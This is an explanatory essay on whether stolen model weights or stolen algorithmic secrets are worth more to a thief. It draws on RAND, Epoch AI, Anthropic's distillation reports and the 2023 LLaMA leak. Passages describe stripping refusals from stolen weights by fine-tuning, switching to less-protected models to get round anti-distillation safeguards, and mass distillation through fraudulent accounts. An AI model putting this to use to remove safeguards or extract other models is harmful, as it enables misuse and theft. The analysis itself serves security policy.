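# The value of stolen algorithmic secrets compared with stolen model weights

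## What can be stolen from an AI developer?

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google owns two things that a thief would particularly want. One is the finished model's weights, a very large file of numbers stored on the developer's computers. The other is its algorithmic secrets, the field's term for unpublished knowledge of how to make models better, or cheaper to build and run. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, but would need enough computers and skilled staff to build models from the secrets. What developers should guard first, and how long a company or a country can keep a technical lead, depend partly on which of the two is worth more, to whom and for how long.

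A developer can also lose product plans, customer data and customer identities, as Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Losing these can hurt a company badly, but they don't give a thief a model or a way to make one.

### How a model is made

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, that training sets. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the model works through a very large number of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights, the code that arranges them into a network and suitable computers can run the model to get answers or work from it, which is called inference.

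Training an AI model takes compute (computing power), data and algorithms. These are expensive at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the companies that build them. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

The research group Epoch AI found that the training run for the final model took a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments because they have many plausible ideas and must find out which ones work at scale. Stolen algorithmic secrets would largely consist of the results of these experiments, which the thief would get without paying to run them.

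### What a training recipe contains

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces a particular model. Developers usually withhold at least part of it, even when they release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 among recent open-weight releases, most of which leave the training data and the complete recipe undisclosed or only partly documented. Instella-MoE is itself small by current standards, but its developers published everything, so it gives a fair idea of what a recipe looks like.

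A developer's algorithmic secrets include the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network. Instella-MoE, for example, has 27 layers, and in 26 of them a routing step sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to six of 64 small sub-networks, plus two that every token passes through. The secrets also include the training data and the order in which the model sees it. Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, then on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, then on long documents that raised the amount of text it can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Next came fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of examples, chosen here to fix weaknesses the team had found. Two more stages taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones and to follow instructions. Every stage has its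 own settings, such as the weight given to predicting one extra token ahead (0.3 in the first stage, 0.1 in the second and none after that). The code that runs all of this across many chips can also be stolen.

Most of these choices look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know how the alternatives performed. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model on 200 billion tokens with and without a small gate in one component, and the gate raised the average test score from 49.86 to 50.33. A change to the way layers connect barely affected the scores but made training 12.7% faster. A recipe consists largely of small results like these. Someone who has only the weights can see that the gate is there, but not how much it helped or what else the team tried. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, makes the general point that others cannot reconstruct a training run from weights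 released without the data and recipe.

### The secrets themselves

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of what counts as an algorithmic secret. It defines "algorithmic insights" as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and sorts them by when a developer uses them. Its examples are all techniques that have since become public.

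Some insights concern training itself. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger network or to train a smaller network on more data. The "Chinchilla" results of 2022 showed that developers usually trained networks that were too large on too little data. This finding affects how a very large budget should be spent, and its main point can be stated in one sentence.

Post-training insights concern how to improve a model after its initial training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Such methods tend to cost little compared with the original training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly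 from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

Inference insights make a trained model faster, cheaper to run or more capable. One example is speculative decoding, which gets text to the user sooner by having a small, fast model draft the next stretch of text and the large model check it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition but include methods for cleaning and selecting data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains people credit to better algorithms may come from better data. If so, a thief who takes the methods without the data could gain less than expected.

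Secrets also differ from weights in their physical form. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes and must be stored as a file. An insight may be a trick that one engineer can explain to another over lunch, or a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. A recipe commonly exists at once in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it. The value of an insight to a thief also depends on whether it carries over to other models and hardware, and on how long its advantage lasts. That advantage ends when something better replaces the insight, the developer publishes it, or a competitor finds it independently.

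### Putting algorithms and compute on one scale

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computers, so researchers often express the two together as effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is the compute a developer uses, A is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to some reference, and E is the compute that would give the same result with the reference algorithms. A technique's compute multiplier is the factor by which it raises A. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the multiplier at scale C as f(C), where a new training method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the old one achieves with C.

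Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and algorithms three times as efficient as the published ones, so its effective compute is 3 × 100 = 300. A rival with 50 units and only the published algorithms has an effective compute of 1 × 50 = 50, a sixth of the developer's. If the rival steals the developer's algorithms and can use them fully, its effective compute rises to 3 × 50 = 150, half the developer's. The remaining gap exists because the developer has twice as much compute. To reach 150 with published algorithms, the rival would need 150 units of compute, three times what it has.

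Real multipliers can change with scale, which is why the definition uses f(C) instead of a fixed number. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI reports them, replacing an older network design (the LSTM) with a modern Transformer gave a multiplier of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. So the same secret can be worth more to a thief with a large cluster than to one with a small cluster. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economics of AI automation, adds that a single number does not distinguish between reaching an old capability with less compute and reaching a new one, and that algorithmic progress may be faster at the first. A thief hoping to catch up and a thief hoping to overtake could therefore value the same technique quite differently. Major AI companies still use the concept in their planning, according to *GATE*,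 and it remains the most convenient unit for comparing a secret with a stock of chips.

### Using a model and being able to build one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model and fine-tune it without doing any research. A stolen insight gives what they call a generative advantage, since the thief can apply it to successive models and adapt it to its own equipment. They conclude that certain insights are, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

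The invented numbers above show how the comparison changes over time. Suppose the rival with 50 units steals the weights but not the algorithms. It immediately has a model that took 300 units of effective compute, six times what it could have managed alone. But it still has to train its own next model with published methods, so doubling its computers to 100 units gives it only 100 units of effective compute. If it had stolen the algorithms instead, it would have had no new model to run on the first day, but the same doubling would give it 300 units, enough to match the model it could have stolen. Another doubling would let it surpass that model.

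RAND uses RLHF as an example. An adversary who had learned the core of the technique before publication could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable, though it would not have obtained a model.

A stolen training recipe is of little direct use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief who lacks them might still sell it to someone who has them. The same limit applies to fully open work. *Puro-2B* notes that a training pipeline can be fully reproducible and still cost too much for a small research group to rerun.

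Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue for this contrast but do not try to quantify it. There are also exceptions on both sides. A thief can use a stolen model to help build the next one, for instance by distillation (training another model on its outputs). And some secrets are useful almost immediately. RAND itself notes that post-training and inference techniques are often cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model that anyone can download.

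### Where opinions differ

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets were then more urgent to protect than model weights, and that they could be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He thought China would not gain much from stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, without the secrets behind it. He expected weights to matter a great deal a few years later, above all once a model could automate AI research.

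Others treat the weights as the main asset. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), described them as an AI organisation's "crown jewels" because they combine the results of all the spending on compute, data and algorithms, and because a thief needs only the architecture and enough compute for inference to use them. But the report focused on weights partly because a huge file is easier to guard than an idea that many engineers need to know.

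A third group thinks that compute matters more than either secrets or weights. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that copying innovations can make up for having a tenth of the compute. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with an equally good model but fewer chips can run fewer "AI employees".

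### What a real break-in might take

Some known incidents clearly involve algorithmic secrets, and others model weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of how the company designed its systems, and notes that prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

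Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that anyone able to steal a frontier model's weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. The weights alone reveal the model's architecture but, in Banerjee's view, not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents.

A useful way to compare stolen weights with stolen secrets is by how much each adds for a thief who already has the other. The value the weights add is the value of both together minus the value of the secrets alone, and the value the secrets add is calculated the same way. For a well-equipped rival that already has the code and documents, the weights provide a working model immediately and save the cost and delay of a training run. If the same rival has only the weights, the secrets add the means to train a successor. A criminal group that owns a few servers and doesn't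 intend to train models gets nearly all of its value from the weights, and the secrets add little beyond their resale value.

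## What can a thief do with stolen weights?

### Running the model

The most direct use of stolen weights is to run the model, which gives the thief work of the same quality as the developer sells. The main limit is how many chips the thief has.

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to the model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased, the company could release it and undercut the thief. A public service could also expose the theft, since a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any service it suspects. So a thief would probably keep the model for private use.

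The cost of private use depends on how much compute each answer takes. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which improves the answer but takes more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rising inference costs could make stolen weights less valuable. Ord supposes that developers stop increasing training compute at about the level of GPT-4 and instead use 100 times more compute on each task. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute helps about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so the hundredfold increase is equivalent to about 25 times more training compute.

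Stealing the weights would save a thief the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated was falling about fourfold a year, but the thief would still have to pay for inference. If the model were used as heavily as the leading models are, inference would cost much more than training. The thief could also run fewer copies, because chips that could run a million copies of a model that answers immediately could run only 10,000 copies of one that needs 100 times as much compute.

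This argument depends on training compute levelling off, which doesn't seem to have happened. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese developers had grown, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Ord also considers a case in which developers use the extra inference during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find good moves, its developers trained the network to predict those moves without the search, and they repeated the cycle. In this case the benefit of the extra inference ends up in the weights, so a thief would get it without having to run that inference.

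Ord's point about running costs is strongest for a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale. Someone who needs answers to a few hard problems might be willing to pay 100 times more for each answer.

### Changing the model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that check users' requests and block some of them. A stolen copy runs without the classifiers because they are not part of the weights. It still refuses dangerous requests, but a thief can remove this behavior by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. This takes little data or compute compared with the original training. The result is what Banerjee calls a "helpful-only" model, which could assist with mass surveillance or weapons development. Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, so the original model's abilities still limit how dangerous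 the copy can be.

A copy of a model without its safeguards is worth most when those safeguards work well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, then the most capable publicly available Claude model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it judged to be less well protected. With Fable's weights, Zhipu could have run the model without the classifiers and trained it not to refuse.

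A thief can also fine-tune a model to do a particular job better by training it on examples of the work, such as reports in a certain language or code for an unusual system. People did this a lot with Meta's leaked LLaMA model. The main difficulty is getting good examples, and fine-tuning can make the model worse at other things.

A thief with more compute could continue training where the developer stopped. The thief could train the model on recent text or do more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the model must generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute, and that another model's text cannot replace them. Stolen weights already contain the results of the developer's reinforcement learning. A rival who can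 only buy the model's answers has to do that training on its own model.

A thief who continued training the model would still lack the exact training data, their order and the complete training state. *Puro-2B* lists these among the things that developers leave out when they release weights. The thief would also have to find workable settings by experiment.

### Distilling it into another model

In distillation, the stolen model is the teacher and the new model is the student. The student may be a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or one the thief designed.

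In the original version of the method, the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then choosing one. If the teacher gives token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training adjusts the student to reduce

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero only when the two models agree on every token. Suppose the teacher gives "begin" a probability of 70%, "start" 25% and everything else 5%. A student that copies these numbers learns from this one position that "start" would also have been a reasonable choice. A student that sees only the finished text learns that the teacher wrote "begin". It could learn the same thing from a large number of similar sentences, so the probabilities mainly reduce the amount of text it needs.

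Customers cannot see these probabilities for most frontier models, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so outsiders have to work from the model's text. A thief with the weights can calculate the probabilities for any text, including text the student has just generated, and so can focus training on the student's mistakes. But running the teacher alongside the student roughly doubles the compute.

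That cost can cancel out the savings. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used by the whole process and found that ordinary fine-tuning gave better results for that energy than distillation when the teacher's output served only one student. Distillation could still be worthwhile when several students or experiments shared the same output. It is therefore more useful to a thief who plans to train a series of models than to one who wants a single small copy.

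The gain also depends on how good the student already is. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved 0.76% of a set of school mathematics problems before any extra training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on worked solutions from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it solved between 52% and 55%. On harder problems, it scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone. This student started near zero, so its results are a poor guide to what an established competitor would gain.

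*DistillGuard* (2026) started with a better student, which already solved 68.4% of a set of competition problems. After distillation from a related model twice its size, it solved 67.8%. Training the student on the teacher's answers without the reasoning lowered its score to 31.4%.

### Generating training data

A thief can also use the stolen model to produce synthetic data for training future models. The stolen model can write new examples, clean up existing ones, set problems or grade another model's answers. Much of what people now call distillation is this use of synthetic data. Interconnects describes synthetic data as arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day.

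Ord explains why a strong model with plenty of compute is particularly useful for generating training data. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, the model can try many solutions and keep only the ones that work. In other fields, it could write many essays, revise them several times and keep the best. Each example kept takes a lot of inference, so the thief is again limited by chips. Training a better model on these examples also takes research. According to Interconnects, researchers have often seen text from a particular teacher model unexpectedly make a student model worse.

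### How much compute distillation saves

The most useful public figures come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and distilled it into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and its active parameters are those it uses for each token.

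| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using only about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The larger of these models kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. These estimates differ so widely that it is hard to trust either as a measure of general ability.

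There is little broader evidence on how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it explains at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's small models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and in one comparison people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Based on cases like these, the Epoch AI essay tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

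If the saving is fourfold, a rival with 10 units of compute could do as well as if it had 40, while the leader has 100. The rival would also be approaching a level the leader had already reached. Epoch AI expects distillation to help mainly with catching up, and notes that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

R1's weights are public, and DeepSeek could train the student models on R1's full reasoning. DeepSeek's results are therefore closer to what a thief with stolen weights could achieve than to what a paying customer of a closed model could.

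### What weights add to paid access

Anyone who can pay for a model can already collect its answers and train on them, although AI companies usually forbid this. A thief with the weights would also get the probabilities described above and the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers who connect their software to Claude receive its reasoning encrypted, so they can send it back for the next step but cannot read it. A thief running the model on their own computers could read all of it.

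Training a model on another model's full reasoning, rather than on summaries of it, can considerably improve the result. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and the second scored 71.8%, as 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

A thief with the weights also avoids usage limits and account closures, but has to supply the computers to run the model, which paid access includes. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers use American models partly because getting into a service that excludes them is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. A rival short of chips might find it easier to buy a billion answers than to generate them with a stolen model.

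A thief can't buy access to a model that its developer keeps to itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the general public cannot use. Developers also keep some models in-house to generate training data. Banerjee thinks that stealing an unreleased model would be especially valuable if the model could speed up the thief's own AI research, and perhaps not very valuable otherwise.

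### How far paid access already replaces theft

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. By Anthropic's account, the companies mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, whereas a thief with the older model's weights would have had to steal the new weights too.

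None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic reported much larger figures in September. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. It also said that some developers had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

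OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Three American government agencies did the same, naming six Chinese companies and calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

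*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July, after American officials said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to make its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claim and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

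Xian's argument about timing is a fair objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's September figures, which mainly concern its Opus models. Those figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, but the ministry largely defended the practice in its reply.

The companies' gains are harder to estimate. Interconnects estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share was negligible. Overall, Interconnects did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, partly because they still had to do their own reinforcement learning.

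That judgement came before the September figures. If Alibaba's exchanges were of the same length, they alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Token counts are a crude measure, since some companies also used Claude to grade and clean data, but at this scale the February estimate may well be too low. Even so, the public evidence doesn't establish that distillation is "the core" of these companies' work.

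For a rival that mainly wants to improve its own models, paid access has probably been a good substitute for stealing the weights of a released model, but it may become a worse one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If other developers manage the same, stealing the weights of released models will become more attractive. But distillers can move to less protected models, as Zhipu did, and according to Interconnects, stopping distillation completely is almost impossible.

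### What weights show of the recipe

The architecture is the easiest part of the recipe to recover. The weights file lists each block of numbers with its size and often its name, which helps a thief work out what each layer does. Some details are missing, such as the simple mathematical functions applied between layers, but a thief could try the common ones and see which works best.

Nobody knows how hard this would be for a very unusual model. In an online discussion titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant estimated that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. The same person pointed out that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to run properly took considerable effort, even though a paper described the model and a faulty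 version of the code was available.

Researchers have also begun to recover some information about training. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the mixture of data used to fine-tune a model by comparing its weights before and after fine-tuning. They blended the two sets of weights in different proportions to imitate the missing stages of training, and looked for the traces that each type of data had left. At best, their estimates of each type's share were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2. Both models are very small by current standards, and the method requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which a thief may not have.

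A thief might be able to use similar data in place of the original training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used a model's weights to select suitable documents from a large collection of text. In some cases, a model trained on the selected documents came close to the original's performance. The paper concentrated on fine-tuning data, and nobody yet knows how much more a thief could extract. Neither recovering the original data nor finding similar data would reveal the order of the training stages, the settings or the results of failed experiments.

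Banerjee allows an exception for a model that has learned from its developer's internal documents, which also covers a model that keeps learning while the developer's staff use it. A thief could ask such a model about the company's methods. A reader of Banerjee's essay doubted that this would work, arguing that current frontier models do not reveal to users how their developers trained them and that the information is probably not in their training data. Whether the information is there depends on the developer, which can keep its research documents out of the training data.

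## What did the LLaMA leak and later open releases show?

In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a strong language model made by Meta, on the internet. Meta had published much of the recipe a week earlier, so the leak came close to a natural experiment: outsiders had a good description of how to build the model before they had the model itself.

### What Meta published and what leaked

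Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of the training text and their shares, including 67% from English web pages in the Common Crawl archive and 4.5% from Wikipedia. It gives the number of layers, learning rate and batch size for every model, and describes three changes to the standard network design, all taken from earlier published work. It also explains why Meta trained its two smaller models on a trillion tokens, when the Chinchilla results suggested about 200 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model. A small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one of the same quality. The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most tests.

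Meta did not release its training code, and anyone who wanted to reproduce the models from the paper needed a lot of chips. The smallest model took 82,432 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and the largest took just over a million, or about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. The whole project occupied that cluster for about five months. By Meta's estimates, the four final training runs used less than a third of the project's energy. The rest presumably went to experiments and failed attempts, and readers of the paper got the conclusions without having to repeat that work.

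Meta was stricter with the weights, which it gave to researchers approved case by case, under a licence that barred commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a big technology company's proprietary AI model. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and LLaMA became the most powerful language model that anyone could download. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta sent takedown requests, but these couldn't remove the copies people already had. It told reporters it would keep sharing its research, as Fortune (2023) noted.

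### What outsiders built in four weeks

Most people's computers could not run even the smaller models at first. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop by storing each weight in 4 bits. That shrank the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 gigabytes. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running it the next day. He later recalled Gerganov's warning that the program was "hacked in an evening" and might not work. By 13 March other people had the smallest model running, very slowly, on a $55 hobby computer and a phone.

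That same day a Stanford team released Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that the original LLaMA could continue a text but had little training in following instructions. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for its text-davinci-003 model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five students on the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

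A group from several universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group spent about $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The group then had OpenAI's GPT-4 score Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, though the group called the test "non-scientific".

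| Model | Starting point | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | none | 82,432 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | LLaMA | about 24 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | none | 135,168 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | LLaMA | about 190 |

Alpaca's training took about one GPU-hour for every 3,400 that Meta had spent on the same model, and Vicuna's about one for every 700.

The leak was responsible for only some of this. Stanford's team was the kind of academic group Meta was approving, so it may have had the weights legitimately. The leak mattered more for people Meta would never have approved, or who would not have bothered to apply.

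Alpaca also tested the reverse case, because Stanford published the recipe and the data but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. Withholding the weights made little difference. Within weeks Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, had published a version called Alpaca-LoRA, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports, and people could repeat the training in a few hours on one gaming graphics card. Taori and colleagues had expected that releasing the weights would add very little risk once the recipe was out, because the recipe was so simple.

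Wang's version used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A layer of a network holds a grid of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in the grid. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + B × A

Here B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. In the smallest LLaMA, a typical grid has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. People could also share these corrections without sharing Meta's weights.

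Someone who already had LLaMA and Alpaca's recipe would have saved about $600 and a few hours by getting Alpaca's weights. The weights of the largest LLaMA would have saved far more, because its final training run alone would have cost somewhere between $1.6 million and $4 million at the hourly rates implied by the Vicuna and Alpaca budgets.

### Better style, much the same ability

Closer testing showed that these models were weaker than reported. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the models trained on a broad mixture of answers did no better than they had before fine-tuning, and sometimes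 did worse. The models had learned to give confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the errors in them.

Narrow imitation worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 generated examples of one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. Starting from a larger base model improved general ability far more than adding imitation data did.

Most of what Alpaca and Vicuna could do was already in LLaMA's weights, and the cheap training mainly made those abilities easier to use. That finding dates from 2023, however, and the models DeepSeek later trained on R1's reasoning gained real ability in mathematics because they had better data and stronger starting models.

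### Who gained from the leak

Meta's big rivals had little use for the weights. The largest LLaMA was roughly level with Google's PaLM, which Google already had, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 within weeks. The weights helped people who could not have trained such a model themselves. Schneier observed in *Open-Source LLMs* (2023) that most of the new open models were built on LLaMA. Their makers could have read the LLaMA paper and started from scratch, but hardly any had the chips. One exception was the AI chip maker Cerebras, which trained a family of models from scratch in March 2023 using the Chinchilla results and another published technique.

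The LLaMA leak is an imperfect experiment because the paper came out only a week earlier. Nobody can know what outsiders would have done with only the recipe for a year.

The same leak made misuse easier. CyberScoop wrote at the time that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical skill, but ten days later Stanford had published instructions for fine-tuning it on a student budget. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said Meta now had the worst of both approaches, because the model was still officially closed to the public but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

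### "We have no moat"

A Google engineer drew a much bigger conclusion in an internal memo from April 2023, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune named the engineer as Luke Sernau.

Sernau's case rested on speed and cost. Hobbyists with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. LLaMA had first run on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds a token, and the memo reported that models now ran on the same phone at 5 tokens a second. Sernau expected cheap LoRA updates to accumulate until they outweighed the advantage of a larger model, making it a handicap to retrain a giant model from scratch. Sernau also thought secrecy gave Google little protection, since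 its researchers regularly left for competitors and took their knowledge with them. The memo called Meta the clear winner because thousands of people were now improving its design for free.

Patel and Ahmad published the memo but disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it, though he told an interviewer that it was probably genuine, as TechYes reported.

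Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, a British consultancy's history of the subject, takes the opposite view and finds that after three years the memo looks like a prediction. That seems about half right. Free models did stay close enough to the frontier to be worth using, and Meta did embrace outside developers. Its next model, Llama 2, allowed commercial use by everyone except companies with 700 million or more monthly users. But the memo relied on ratings like Vicuna's to claim that the best open models were almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues undermined that claim within the month. Giant models didn't become a handicap either, and by Scott Logic's own figures the estimated cost of a single leading training run rose from about $79 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The open-weight models that did catch up in some areas came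 from companies with large clusters of their own, such as DeepSeek, rather than from people stacking $100 corrections on a leaked model.

### What later releases add

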